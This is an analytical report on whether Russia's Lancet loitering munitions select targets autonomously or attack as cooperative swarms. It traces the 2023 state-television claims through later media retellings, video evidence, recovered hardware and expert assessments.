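# Russian claims that Lancet drones attack as autonomous swarms

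## The Lancet and what a swarm would have to do

The Lancet is a Russian loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that can circle over an area before it dives on a target and destroys itself. ZALA Aero, a drone maker in Izhevsk, first showed it in June 2019. ZALA is part of the firearms manufacturer Kalashnikov Concern, which belongs to the state arms conglomerate Rostec. Russian forces tried out the Lancet in Syria and have used it in Ukraine since the summer of 2022.

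Russia uses the Lancet mostly against artillery. In 2023 Russian gunners had a laser-guided shell, the Krasnopol, with a range of 25 km, but moving a gun close enough to use it exposed the gun to Ukrainian fire. The Lancet had a range of 40 km. *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026), a study for the London defence institute RUSI, cites just over 1,800 recorded uses of the Lancet in 2024, about 1,300 of them against guns and rocket launchers. The count comes from LostArmour, a pro-Russian website that tracks Ukrainian losses.

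In July 2023 Russian state television announced that a new Lancet model, Izdeliye 53, would attack in swarms whose members divide the targets among themselves. The claim raises the questions of whether a Lancet chooses its own target and whether Lancets cooperate in flight. A weapon could do either without the other, and the ordinary Lancet strike, as Russian sources describe it, requires neither.

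### The family and its product numbers

ZALA numbers its munitions with the word *izdeliye*, Russian for "product". Izdeliye 51 is the larger Lancet, also called Lancet-3, and Izdeliye 52 is the smaller Lancet-1. Some outlets reverse the two. *Product-53* (2023), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, gives the pairing used here, and www1.ru's *New launcher developed for Lancet series kamikaze drone* (2025) describes "Product 51" as the largest of the series. ZALA's *Evolution of the Lancet-E RUK capabilities at UMEX 2026* likewise calls the 51E, where E marks an export version, the most powerful munition in the range. Rostec's *Rosoboronexport Unveils Lancet-E System at Army 2024* (2024) lists the two munitions and a reconnaissance drone, the Z-16-E, as the aircraft in the export package.

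Both munitions have grown since 2019. The recent figures below come from three reports on arms fairs: Mandal's *DSA 2026*, Novichkov's *Dubai Airshow 2025*, and Army Recognition's *Russia presents ZALA Z-51E kamikaze drone to Malaysia for rapid strikes*.

| | Izdeliye 51 (Lancet-3) | Izdeliye 52 (Lancet-1) |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off weight | 12 kg at first; up to 18 kg in the current export version | 5 kg at first |
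| Payload | 3 kg at first; now 5 kg | 1 kg at first; now 3 kg |
| Range | 40 km; upgraded export version 45 km | 25 km; upgraded export version 35 km |
| Endurance | 40 minutes; upgraded export version 50 minutes | upgraded export version 30 minutes |
| Launch | vehicle-mounted catapult, or a newer single-use launcher | pneumatic catapult |

The Lancet-1 of 2019 weighed 5 kg in total and carried a 1 kg payload, so today's Izdeliye 52, with its 3 kg payload, is presumably heavier. Russia's own versions may also have a longer range than the export ones. ZALA's *The Lancet* gives a range of more than 50 km for both products, while a Ukrainian military spokesperson spoke of 70 to 100 km in late 2023.

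The larger Lancet cruises at roughly 90 to 110 km/h and dives at up to 300 km/h, according to Army Recognition, which puts its price at $35,000 to $40,000. *Mass Precision Strike*, an earlier RUSI study by Bronk and Watling, gives a price of $30,000, based on ZALA's own documents, and prices an American Javelin anti-tank missile at around $170,000. The Lancet's low price matters because any equipment it has to carry for swarming adds to it.

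### An ordinary strike

At an exhibition in Baku in 2024, the Russian state arms exporter showed videos of the whole procedure, which Novichkov describes in *ADEX 2024*. First, a Z-16 reconnaissance drone flies over the area of interest, finds a target and sends the data to a ground control station. The crew there decides what to attack and which munition to send, depending on the target's type and distance.

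Faragasso, in *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*, describes a crew of two who carry the Lancet to the launch point in a case, unfold it and launch it from a catapult. With the single-use launcher, one person can launch it in under a minute. www1.ru reports that the launch point can also be a considerable distance from the control station, so the soldier who launches a Lancet need not be the one who flies it.

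Kaushal and Cranny-Evans give the Z-16 an endurance of four hours and the Lancet 40 minutes. At 100 km/h, a Lancet takes 24 minutes to reach a target 40 km away, which leaves about a quarter of an hour to search. So it makes sense for the Z-16 to find the target first and keep watching it until the Lancet arrives.

While the Lancet flies, the Z-16 also relays its radio link, because a drone close to the ground easily loses contact with a distant control station, while a higher aircraft can have a line of sight to both. If the target moves, the crew uses the Z-16's live data to redirect the Lancet. During the final approach, the operator corrects its flight using a video camera or thermal imager in its nose. This is a human-in-the-loop arrangement, in which a person chooses or approves each target, and here the same crew also steers the drone. The Z-16 stays to film the result, and its operator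 can order another strike if the Lancet missed. By 2024, Russian crews routinely sent Lancets one after another until one hit.

An August 2026 article for the Russian state news site Vesti, Mironov's *В ВС РФ рассказали о связке дронов ZALA и "Ланцет"* (2026), closely matches this account. It quotes a senior drone operator with the call sign Ketl. The ZALA drone takes off, stays over the target and acts as a relay for the Lancet, which then makes its approach. "We guided it literally to the ground," the operator said. According to the article, ZALA drones serve as scouts and relays for Lancets of every type. One operator cannot speak for every unit, and a soldier talking to state media has reasons to leave things out. But Vesti belongs to the same state broadcaster that aired the swarm announcement in 2023, and it was still describing a piloted weapon three years later, though it had good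 reason to advertise a self-directing one. ArmyInform's *Ukraine’s Military Intelligence Releases Detailed Information on Russian Loitering Munitions* (2026) reported that Ukrainian military intelligence also said in March 2026 that an operator guides the Lancet in real time, though it added that Russia was trying to build in elements of autonomous targeting.

Kaushal and Cranny-Evans mention a variation in which Lancets are sent out to hunt using only their own cameras. They describe this as hunting "independently", which in context means without a reconnaissance drone. A person may well have been watching the video.

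### Izdeliye 53

The swarm claim centres on a different aircraft, which Sputnik attributes to Aeroscan, a ZALA affiliate. Sputnik describes four large wings that unfold at launch, a rear propeller, a bulbous downward-facing camera and a payload of up to 5 kg. The aircraft lacks the small rear wings of the older Lancets. Faragasso notes that it closely resembles the Israeli Hero-120 munition.

Izdeliye 53 has new packaging as well as a new airframe. It comes in a sealed tube used for storage, transport and launch, so crews don't have to assemble it in the field and set it on a pneumatic rail, as they do with an ordinary Lancet. Four tubes can be combined into a two-by-two block that a light vehicle can carry. Aviacionline's *Russia readies next generation Lancet suicide drones for use in Ukraine* connects this four-tube container with salvo attacks, and Faragasso likewise says it allows several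 launches in short succession.

That is a real advance in how fast a small crew can launch munitions, but it doesn't affect what the munitions do in flight, and the tubes would work just as well for drones with four separate pilots.

### Four abilities that go by one name

Reports about Lancet "swarms" conflate four abilities that require different equipment: launching many munitions at once, holding a lock on a target, choosing a target, and cooperating in flight.

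A salvo is several munitions launched close together that don't need to communicate with each other. It requires launchers, crews and a timetable, but no sensors or computers beyond those each munition would carry if launched alone. Bronk and Watling point to Russia's attacks with the Shahed-136, a long-range attack drone. These attacks look coordinated from the ground because planners coordinate them before take-off, staggering the launches and laying out the routes so that the drones reach a defended site from several directions at nearly the same time.

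Operators and radio spectrum limit how many munitions people can steer at once. According to a guest commentary for RUSI, when each operator controls one aircraft, every extra aircraft adds another video feed and decision loop, which turns a mission into a set of individual sorties. Ukrainian teams with cheap first-person-view drones often have to stay 500 m apart so that their signals do not interfere. The correspondent in the July 2023 broadcast, as EurAsian Times recounts, asked viewers to imagine 20 or 30 launchers firing together and called that a swarm attack, but the scene as described was only a large salvo.

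A target lock is software that keeps a drone aimed at an object that a person has already picked. The drone needs a camera and a processor quick enough to find the object in each new frame and correct the flight path. Once the operator has set the lock, the drone no longer needs the radio link to stay on course. This makes it less vulnerable to electronic warfare, the jamming or deceiving of the radio and satellite signals on which a drone relies. Bronk and Watling say the Lancet-3M, a later version of the large Lancet, homes in on its target this way during its final descent.

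A lock does not require the drone to select a target, because tracking software can follow an object without classifying it. The operator judges whether the object is a howitzer, and the software will follow an inflatable decoy just as readily.

In autonomous target selection, the drone itself finds an object, classifies it and decides to attack it, within limits set before launch. Its camera has to pick out small objects against a cluttered background, from far enough away to leave time for a dive. The drone needs recognition software trained on the right kinds of vehicle and a computer that can run it in flight. It must also track its own position, possibly while satellite navigation is jammed, to stay within its geographical limits. Cameras fail in cloud, fog and heavy rain. Radar seekers work better in these conditions but cost much more.

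A system can find and classify a target without deciding to attack it, for example by drawing a box around a gun on the operator's screen and leaving the decision to the operator. So it matters which aircraft carries the software and what happens to its output. Two descriptions from 2025 place such software in different aircraft, and neither mentions a decision to attack. When ZALA presented its export system in Dubai, it placed the new machine vision in the Z-16E reconnaissance drone, to detect, identify and track targets. Earlier that year, Novichkov's *IDEX 2025* reported that the munitions themselves automatically search for and identify priority targets.

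A weapon can select a target without communicating with other weapons. Bronk and Watling note that anti-tank mines are in principle autonomous weapons, as are missiles with active seekers such as the British Brimstone. But a minefield is not a swarm, and ten Lancets that each picked a target without knowing about the other nine might all dive on the same truck.

A cooperative swarm is a group of drones that exchange information or observe one another in flight and adjust their actions accordingly, including which drone attacks which target. Bronk and Watling's somewhat narrower definition requires a network of at least four aircraft. Drone light shows achieve something similar with very simple machines, because a central computer on the ground tracks and directs every drone. This would not work near a front line, because terrain and jamming would break the links and the enemy would disable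 the whole swarm by striking the control station.

By their account, each drone therefore has to carry its own sensors, a fast datalink that resists jamming, and a computer and software that can combine its own sensor data with what the other drones send and react in real time. Assigning targets so that two drones do not hit the same one is easier than telling a destroyed target from one that needs a second hit, which takes much better sensors and processing.

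None of this depends on recent advances in AI. Bronk and Watling cite older Russian anti-ship missiles that fly in a group, with one climbing to search for ships while the rest stay low over the sea. Russian engineers evidently know how to make weapons work together, so a cooperating Lancet is plausible. It would be harder to build this ability into a munition that costs about as much as a family car, when crews may already need two or three per target. Drones that cooperate would not necessarily select their own targets, since an operator could mark five guns on a screen and let the drones divide them up.

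The everyday pairing of a Z-16 and a Lancet is the most confusing case, because the two aircraft do exchange data in flight. The Z-16 passes the operator's commands to the Lancet, and the Lancet sends back video. People on the ground make the adjustments. In a cooperative swarm, a drone would have to change what it does in response to another drone without anyone telling it to, for example by turning away from a gun that its neighbour had just hit.

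## What ZALA and Russian state media claimed

On 16 July 2023 the Russian state channel Rossiya 1 broadcast a long report on the Lancet in its weekly news programme, *Vesti Nedeli*. Alexander Rogatkin, a special correspondent, toured ZALA's factory with Alexander Zakharov, the company's chief designer. Much of what other outlets later published about Lancet swarms goes back to a short part of their conversation. Unlike several later accounts, MEMRI's *Russian TV Report About 'Lancet' Kamikaze Drones* (2023), an English transcript from an American group that monitors foreign media, distinguishes what each man said.

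### The broadcast of July 2023

The report was as much an advertisement as a news item. Rogatkin said that Lancet production had grown as much as fiftyfold since the start of the war, and that ZALA had already stocked several Lancets for every NATO tank that was in Ukraine or had yet to arrive. After describing the ordinary Lancet strike, which uses a reconnaissance drone, he presented Izdeliye 53 as a sensation that secrecy prevented him from showing in full.

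| Statement | Speaker | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| A multiple launcher replaces the catapult, for group strikes | Rogatkin | Izdeliye 53 |
| A neural network joins the drones; when one finds a group of targets, all know of it and each picks its own | Rogatkin | Izdeliye 53, with the method "worked out" on earlier Lancets |
| Combat experiments ran without human participation | Zakharov | not specified |
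| A person sets the area and can set the type of target | Zakharov | not specified |
| A drone that sees a tank and a radar attacks the radar | Zakharov | not specified |
| Electronic warfare cannot throw the drone off course | Zakharov, agreeing with Rogatkin | the Lancet in general |

The swarm claim comes from Rogatkin. He said that the new Lancet "should fit" the concept of network-centric warfare, a doctrine of linking sensors and weapons so that they work from the same information. His wording is a little muddled, because a neural network is software, often used to recognise objects in images, and does not connect one aircraft to another. Connecting them takes a radio link or some other way for the drones to observe each other.

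Zakharov's remark about combat experiments comes directly after Rogatkin's sentence about earlier Lancets, so a viewer would naturally take it as confirmation that ZALA had tested a swarm. But when Rogatkin then asked whether "it" had taken off and found the target by itself, Zakharov described a single drone. He said that a person gives the command and defines the area of attack. If that person specified armoured vehicles, the drone would not attack pickup trucks or soldiers. Among permitted targets, it would choose the more expensive one, such as a radar over a tank.

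Zakharov does not say anywhere in the transcript that Lancets exchange information or divide up targets. He may have said so in a passage that the editors cut, or told Rogatkin before filming. On camera he described autonomous target selection, which does not amount to cooperation. Under his ranking rule, two Lancets with no contact between them would both dive on the radar, and the tank would survive.

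Rogatkin also told viewers that Zakharov does not believe in artificial intelligence. "There is no intelligence there," Zakharov said, arguing that any such system consists of algorithms and decision rules. Zakharov prefers to call it software-defined weaponry, but in the same interview claimed all the capabilities that most people would mean by artificial intelligence. Rejecting the term does not imply that a person picks the targets. A drone that searches an area for radars and attacks the first one it recognises is selecting its target, however simple the rules.

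### The case in the claimants' own terms

If these claims are true, a crew could stop a light vehicle carrying a block of launch tubes, mark out an area, restrict the attack to air-defence equipment and fire. The drones would approach from several sides. When one detected a battery, it would immediately alert the others, and each would attack a different vehicle. If Ukrainian jammers cut the link to the crew, the drones would continue without it. Such a weapon would be a serious problem for any army, and there is an argument for each part of the description.

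Zakharov argued that the drone cannot be jammed because its computer is on board, where an enemy can physically destroy it but cannot interfere with it in any other way. This is plausible, for the same reason that a target lock resists jamming. Analysts with no stake in ZALA's sales also saw jamming as an incentive to make drones more autonomous. In *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine*, a 2022 commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, Gregory Allen noted that many analysts regarded the link to a remote pilot as the weak point of drone weapons. He expected more jamming to make Russia want more autonomy.

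The argument works best for a drone that operates alone. Drones that share what they find need a link to each other, and that link can be jammed too. Rogatkin asked whether Izdeliye 53 would use a secure channel or no channel at all, and Zakharov declined to go into detail. The broadcast promised both complete immunity to jamming and constant sharing of information, which are hard to combine, although a link between drones a few hundred metres apart would be easier to protect than one to a crew 40 km away.

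Denis Fedutinov, editor-in-chief of the Russian magazine *Unmanned Aviation*, told the state news agency RIA Novosti that folding wings and a container launcher would let crews launch several munitions quickly. In the remarks, which EurAsian Times quoted, he said that if these attacked at the same moment from different angles, they could almost certainly disable an air-defence system, and the Lancets would become "air defence killers". Fedutinov admires ZALA, which he ranked among the world's elite drone makers in September 2026, according to Lenta.ru's *Создателей «Ланцета» назвали мировой элитой в сфере БПЛА* (2026). But his argument is sound, because a defender can track and shoot at only so many objects at once and has to turn or reload between them.

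Fedutinov's quoted remarks also support using an uncoordinated salvo, since nothing in them requires the drones to communicate. Cooperating drones would waste fewer strikes. If the first two wrecked the radar, the other eight could turn to the launchers, whereas in an uncoordinated salvo they might keep hitting the wreck.

The only other support for the claim is the assertion that ZALA had already tried the method on earlier Lancets. This would be stronger support than all the rest, but the company did not back it up. The broadcast included no date or location for the experiments, and no number of drones or hits. Zakharov thanked the Defence Ministry for the chance to test weapons of this type in Syria, but he did not say that the automatic attacks took place there.

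In marketing that Allen quoted in 2022, Kalashnikov already called the Lancet a smart weapon "capable of autonomously finding and hitting a target". It also promised that the weapon would create its own navigation field and need no infrastructure on the ground or at sea. Zakharov's account of target selection a year later closely matches Kalashnikov's earlier one. The quoted marketing text has nothing about Lancets sharing targets.

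### How the claim changed in retelling

Within days, EurAsian Times had confused the two speakers. It correctly attributed the remarks about launchers to Rogatkin, but attributed the passage on network-centric warfare to Zakharov. This made a television correspondent's summary look like the designer's own explanation of the idea behind the weapon. The article then quoted Vijainder Thakur, an Indian Air Force veteran, who went beyond anything suggested in the broadcast. He imagined a swarm whose drones carried different warheads for different vehicles and destroyed an entire advancing column in one strike.

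*ZALA AERO's New 'Product 53'*, Chacko's article for the Indian site Frontier India, changed a different part of Zakharov's statement. It replaced his "combat experiments" with a claim that the Lancet had already served in fully autonomous mode during active combat. This could be literally correct, since an experiment in a war zone might be an attack on a real target, but it suggests regular use, and Zakharov had spoken only of a series of trials. The article also calls the small Lancet-1 "Product 51" and uses "Product 53" for both an enlarged catapult-launched Lancet and the new container model, which makes it hard to tell which aircraft is supposed to have done what.

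In August 2023 ZALA's affiliate Aeroscan presented Izdeliye 53 at Army-2023, a Russian arms exhibition. Sputnik then wrote that the drones were designed to fly in groups, communicate, find targets and assign them among themselves. It attributed the idea of a swarm united by a single neural network to unnamed "developers". Aeroscan may well have said this at the exhibition, in which case the company itself was now claiming a swarm. But Sputnik quoted no one from Aeroscan, and its quotations from Zakharov came from the July broadcast. Sputnik also wrote that Izdeliye 53 itself had undergone a series of combat tests, whereas Rogatkin had said in July that the previous generation had been tested.

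By October, Sputnik was treating Lancet swarms as a prospect, although state television had described them three months earlier as already worked out. Sputnik's *Russia's Lancet Drones Just Got Deadlier* (2023) reported on footage in which the words "target acquired" appeared on a Lancet's screen, and quoted an unnamed outlet's prediction that Russia would "in the future" use such drones in swarms for coordinated attacks. The retired colonel Viktor Litovkin told Sputnik that the improved Lancet's performance would depend on how well it could operate as a swarm, and cited old Russian anti-ship missiles that fly in groups to support the idea. The most likely explanation for the change is that Sputnik had no swarm attack to report.

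On the same day, 28 October, *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, October 28, 2023* (Evans, Stepanenko and colleagues, 2023), a daily assessment of the fighting from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, gave the drone one paragraph and hedged nearly every sentence. It said that Russian forces were "reportedly" using a Lancet that could identify targets autonomously, but that use was reportedly not yet widespread. Russian sources claimed that its use had begun on 21 October and that Russian forces were testing the drones for mass synchronised swarm strikes.

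The endnotes cite little evidence for this. For the start of use, Evans and colleagues cited two Telegram posts and Sputnik's article of that day. For the swarm tests, they cited a single post from a Telegram channel called milchronicles. They left the drone out of the assessment's key takeaways and doubted that a payload of three to five kilograms could significantly damage most critical military targets. That doubt seems too strong for the Lancet's usual targets, since a radar is fragile and a loaded missile launcher carries its own explosives, but it shows that the institute was not promoting the weapon.

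At 4:18 the next morning, the newspaper Ukrainska Pravda published *Russian forces use new drone that autonomously identifies targets* (Ivashkiv, 2023), which kept "reportedly" for the targeting system but dropped the hedge on swarm attacks, stating as fact that the Russians were testing them. The article ends with the institute's takeaways, none of which mentions the drone. RBC-Ukraine's *Russian army using new drone that autonomously identifies targets, ISW* made the same change. Espreso's *Russians deploy new attack drone with autonomous target identification capabilities* (2023) went further, saying that the institute's report "confirms this development", although the institute had confirmed only that Russian sources were making the claim.

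Some outlets were more careful about the claims. Charter 97 (2023), a Belarusian opposition site, attributed the claim of automatic targeting to propaganda and used the word "allegedly". Army Recognition, a trade publication, cited "Russian sources" for the swarm tests.

Three Ukrainian publications and an American research institute, the Institute for the Study of War, reported the swarm tests, but all four reports trace back to one Telegram post. The Ukrainian outlets had good reason to warn readers about a dangerous new weapon, and a short news item has little room for qualifications. But because these outlets are hostile to the Russian arms industry, their repetition of its claim can look like independent confirmation. The institute did not treat the matter as settled, and its *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) describes Russia and Ukraine as still racing to develop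 drones of this kind.

### The KUB-BLA a year earlier

Similar claims had already spread about another ZALA loitering munition, the small KUB-BLA, which Kalashnikov announced in 2019. In March 2022 the American magazine WIRED ran a story about its appearance in Ukraine, with a headline about a killer drone and fears of AI in warfare. In the article, WIRED cautioned that it was unclear whether the drone had operated autonomously there. Other outlets repeated the story without the caution, according to CSIS.

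Allen checked the two company statements on which the story relied. One, a press release about ZALA's visual identification software, described drones for industry and agriculture and never mentioned the KUB-BLA or any military use. The other, the 2019 announcement, stated that the drone received its target coordinates either manually or from an image supplied by its sensor. Many readers took the second method for AI, but it may have been only a target lock. A Rostec executive had called the KUB-BLA an analogue of the Israeli Orbiter 1K, whose operators select a target from the drone's video.

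Profiles of the KUB-BLA also credit it with a swarm mode. One source cited for this is a late April 2022 article on the American website 19FortyFive, published more than three years after Kalashnikov's announcement. The sentence Allen quotes from the announcement describes only how a drone gets its coordinates, which is not evidence that drones cooperate in flight. Citing the KUB-BLA as a precedent for Lancet swarms therefore uses one thinly sourced claim to support another.

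The KUB-BLA episode casts more doubt on the claim that Lancets swarm than on the claim that they find targets on their own. In 2022 journalists inferred the KUB-BLA's autonomy from vague documents. The swarm claim in the broadcast comes from a correspondent's description, whereas ZALA's chief designer stated on camera in 2023 that Lancets had found targets without human participation, though his statement could be false or exaggerated.

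### What ZALA said in 2026

In June 2026, at a naval show in Russia, ZALA told the state news agency TASS that a Lancet can complete its attack without human participation if it loses its link to the operator. Lenta.ru's *Раскрыта способность «Ланцета» довести атаку до конца даже без участия человека* (2026) describes this as finishing an attack already begun. According to Vesti, ZALA's IRRA hardware and software system lets the Lancet act autonomously, including under electronic warfare. ZALA said that finishing an attack without a person shortened reaction time and reduced the crew's workload.

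This claim is much smaller than the one Zakharov made three years earlier. He had described a drone that needed a person only to set the area and the type of target. In the 2026 statement, the drone starts with an operator and a working link, and takes over when the link fails. A target lock would be enough for that. The autonomy credited to IRRA could cover more than the last stretch of a dive, but the only example ZALA gave was an interrupted attack.

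ZALA was still promoting radio links that autumn. At the military exercise Centre-2026, its representative Vadim Shevchuk promoted a protected link with a range of more than 250 km, according to Российская газета's *Искусственный интеллект учится на передовой* (2026). The newspaper called the link the foundation for all of ZALA's control systems. This does not contradict the claims of autonomy, because reconnaissance drones need such a link to send back video, but it suggests that ZALA expected people to stay in contact with its aircraft over long distances.

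On 11 November 2026 ZALA announced "Arsenal", an onboard drone computer with accompanying software. According to Lenta.ru, it is compatible with every ZALA drone and processes video and thermal images in flight, without having to send them constantly to a ground station. It can autonomously search for, classify and track objects, and work out the drone's position without satellites by day or night. It also calculates the size, speed, direction and distance of moving objects and shows them on a screen, which implies that a human operator is watching. These are most of the functions a drone would need to select its own targets, but in Lenta.ru's account of the announcement, ZALA does not claim that the drone decides to attack.

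Neither report of the June statement mentions group attack, and neither does Lenta.ru's account of "Arsenal". Allen argued in 2022 that a company that boasted so much about the KUB-BLA would probably have mentioned AI targeting if the drone had it. The same reasoning applies to the Lancet swarm, though with less force, because short announcements leave most things out and some capabilities are secret. But ZALA had let Rossiya 1 advertise the swarm nationwide in 2023, and it could have reported progress in either of these later announcements. One of them was for the launch of a computer that would have been the obvious place for the software.

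## Whether a Lancet chooses its own target

In October 2023, three months after Alexander Zakharov said on television that Lancets had found targets without human participation, Russian Telegram channels published a video that seemed to show one doing so. The munition's nose camera filmed its dive on an RM-70, a Czech-made rocket launcher, about 9 km from the front near Toretsk in eastern Ukraine. According to Defence Blog's *Ukraine raises concerns over AI-powered “Lancet” drone*, the operator first holds the launcher inside a large square frame. A green border then surrounds it, the message "target acquired" appears, and the crosshair stays on the launcher until impact.

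EurAsian Times' *Target Acquired! Russia's Notorious Lancet Kamikaze Drone Can Now Hunt Targets* dates the strike to 18 October and describes a second video from the following days, in which a Lancet dives on a DANA self-propelled gun with a faint green box around its crosshair. It says both drones struck "without human intervention". The RM-70 video does not support this. The operator already had the launcher in the frame when the message appeared, as one would expect if a person had picked the target and then told the software to hold it. Kyiv Independent's *How Russia's homegrown Lancet drone became so feared in Ukraine* (2023) translates the message as "target locked", which fits that sequence better, though Francis Farrell, who wrote the article, also took the message to imply that the drone had found the launcher by itself.

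The Telegram channels credited the strike to Izdeliye 53. Defence Blog wrote that the footage more likely showed an ordinary Lancet, with two X-shaped wings of equal length, running new software. New software would have been worse for Ukraine than a new aircraft, because ZALA could load it onto the Lancets it was already mass-producing. On 3 November Andrii Yusov, a spokesperson for Ukrainian military intelligence, said there was no evidence of mass use of Izdeliye 53, but that Russia was using improved Lancets. Russian sources said the new drone was first used on 21 October, but they may have taken that date from the RM-70 video, which appeared on Telegram that day, three days after the strike.

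### What a box on a screen can show

Tracking software can use an object's position to draw a box around it on the operator's screen, to steer the drone towards it through the autopilot, or to do both. If the software only draws the box, the operator still has to steer. The published video looks much the same in every case, with the box staying on the target as it grows larger, until the picture cuts out. Freedberg (2024) therefore warned in *The revolution that wasn’t*, an article for the American trade publication Breaking Defense, that nobody can tell from video alone whether the software was guiding the drone or only highlighting the target.

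Footage also leaves out the most informative attacks. If jamming cuts the link in both directions, the crew no longer receives pictures from the nose camera, so there would be little video of a Lancet finishing its dive on its own. A reconnaissance drone overhead could film the hit, but its video would not show whether the crew or the software was steering. Even proof that the software steered would not show whether a person or the software had chosen the target.

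### The computer on board

The hardware is easier to establish, because Ukrainian forces have recovered Lancets and taken them apart. Faragasso, who used published images to study the foreign parts in the Lancet-3, reports that one drone contained a Jetson TX2, a compact computer module from the American company NVIDIA. Ukrainian outlets described the find in March 2023, so the Lancet had a computer suited to image recognition before the television report and well before the "target acquired" video. The find also answers Freedberg's concern that a drone with a 3 kg warhead has little room for a powerful computer.

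The module could run software that selects targets, but it could equally run a tracker or a program that draws boxes for an operator. In the body of the study, Faragasso writes that Russian designers can program such modules to identify potential targets, pass the information to a ground operator and help the drone strike accurately. The study's key findings include a stronger claim, that the Lancet seeks and tracks objects autonomously, "alone or in groups". The only source cited for autonomous attack in groups is a *Forbes* article about the "swarming" Lancet, published on 18 July 2023, two days after the Rossiya 1 broadcast. The parts themselves provide no evidence of it. Faragasso also notes that another Russian company, Albatross, uses an NVIDIA module in its M5 reconnaissance drone, which does not attack targets.

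Another automatic function in the study is the timing of detonation. Ukrainian crews put cages around their guns because the cages can interfere with a drone's impact fuse. A Lancet with a rangefinder can explode at a set distance from the target, before it reaches the cage. By then, a person or a machine has already selected the target.

### The lock display disappears

On 14 February 2024, the journalist David Hambling argued in *Forbes* that Russia had switched off the new guidance. As Freedberg recounts, Lancet videos since the autumn had often shown a moving box and a "target locked" message, but Hambling found neither in videos from roughly the previous two weeks. He concluded that ZALA had released the recognition software too early and that "there has been product recall".

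Two weeks of selected videos are weak evidence for a recall. Russian units might have cropped the display or hidden it for secrecy, or the videos might have come from crews with older equipment. But the Institute for the Study of War later described an incident that makes Hambling's reading more likely. In footage published in late January 2024, a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, then veered away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The institute also reported that the lock had glitches in late 2023 and early 2024.

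That miss is better evidence of automatic steering than the successful strikes. An operator with a clear view of a vehicle has no reason to turn towards rubble, but a tracker can drift from its target to a similar-looking patch of the image. The operator could also have lost control for some other reason. If the tracker was at fault, though, the software was flying the drone and was poor at distinguishing its target from rubble.

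The specialists whom Breaking Defense consulted found Hambling's account convincing. Samuel Bendett, an expert on Russian drones at the American research organisation CNA, said "I think it's accurate", though he had also spoken to Hambling for the original article, so his view was not entirely independent. Stacie Pettyjohn, who directs the defence programme at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), said that Russian industry often makes "outlandish claims" and its weapons perform much worse than promised. In CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), published a few days before Hambling's article, Pettyjohn had described the Lancet's autonomous targeting as unverified. The study found that people still piloted most drones on both sides.

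Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, thought the analysis "looks about right" but had seen no independent confirmation, and added, "I don't think one can even exist." Freedberg explains that confirmation would require Russian military documents or the drone's code. Kott's caution applies to both the recall and the original capability. He may be a little too pessimistic, since a captured drone can still contain its software, and Ukrainian specialists have since recovered and studied software from another Russian drone, the V2U.

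None of these experts thought the technology impossible. Bendett expected both sides to move slowly until it worked and then expand its use quickly. Pettyjohn and Kott doubted that it would be worth the cost on the cheapest drones, a view that now looks mistaken.

### What changed by 2025

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War treated the Lancet as the first Russian drone with machine vision, its term for a target lock that works from a memorised image. The institute judged that such drones still relied on people to distinguish targets. In the combat footage it had seen, Lancets hit some guns and rocket launchers but never attacked camouflaged ones. This is weak evidence of the software's limits, because a target that is hard to see is also less likely to produce a good video. Still, a drone that could search an area by itself would be most valuable against hidden guns, and Russia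 had good reason to publicise such a strike.

Stepanenko, Mappes and colleagues (2025), in *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update July 25, 2025*, reported that Russian developers had added machine learning to the Lancet and the Z-16 and extended their range, but had not yet used the Lancet at scale. On 7 July, ZALA demonstrated the new versions to Rosgvardia, Russia's national guard, and claimed that new communication channels and autonomous navigation made them harder to jam. Autonomous navigation helps the drone reach an area, but whether the drone or an operator then chooses the target remains unclear.

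A Ukrainian military expert cited by Stepanenko and colleagues said that Russia was not using Lancets at scale because they require highly specialised operators. If this is accurate, it is strong evidence that Lancets do not routinely select their own targets, since one of the main benefits of that ability would be to let less skilled crews use them. The same expert said that Russian forces had practically stopped using Lancets in 2023, which cannot be right if the LostArmour count of about 1,800 uses in 2024 is even roughly correct. The claim about operators therefore deserves some caution too.

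The update also contains a report that appears to suggest some Lancets can choose their own targets. On 17 July, a Ukrainian command in the Kharkiv region said its forces had destroyed two loitering munitions that resembled Lancets, had the V2U's artificial intelligence and could select targets autonomously. The wording leaves it unclear whether these were modified Lancets or V2Us that looked like them. The two would be easy to confuse, and such mistakes would tend to credit the Lancet with the V2U's abilities.

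### The CSIS case study of ZALA

Kateryna Bondar's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (CSIS, April 2026) gives the most detailed outside account of the Lancet's software. It draws on Russian policy documents, official statements, more than 150 Russian Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian military personnel. ZALA discloses little about its military software, so much of the case study relies on reports of upgrades, an operator's remarks and the company's civilian products.

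Bondar finds gradual progress in recognition. The modernised Lancet reportedly has better sensors and can lock on in poor visibility. ZALA also appears to have retrained its neural networks on larger and better sets of images, so that the drone can aim at a vulnerable part of a vehicle, not just the vehicle as a whole. Bondar infers that the company has collected many pictures of Ukrainian and Western equipment. To aim at a particular part of a tank, the software has to find that part from any angle of approach, which is harder than following a patch of contrast. A Lancet that can do this has much of the recognition ability it would need to select a tank, but it would still have to search an area, tell targets from decoys and wrecks, and attack without an operator's approval.

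In an interview that the CSIS report cites, a Lancet operator described switching on an auxiliary feature called "Ira" during the last phase of an attack, and said it "takes over and does the job", including against fast-moving armoured vehicles. This is the clearest evidence that software steers the Lancet in its final approach. Because the operator activates Ira when the attack is already under way, the software takes over after the target has been chosen. The operator whom Vesti quoted in August 2026 described guiding the Lancet all the way down, so crews may use the feature only when they need it, or some may not have it.

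Bondar traced the name to IRRA, the recognition software on ZALA's civilian drones. It runs on the aircraft and analyses ordinary and thermal video in flight. It looks for faults in energy infrastructure, hot spots in fires and the edges of floods, marks them on the video and sends their coordinates to the ground station. Bondar concludes that the military and civilian drones probably share a software architecture. The matching names alone do not prove this, but sharing would make commercial sense because civilian flights give ZALA a large supply of aerial images and a chance to correct errors before the software goes to the front. In civilian use, a person decides how to respond to what IRRA finds.

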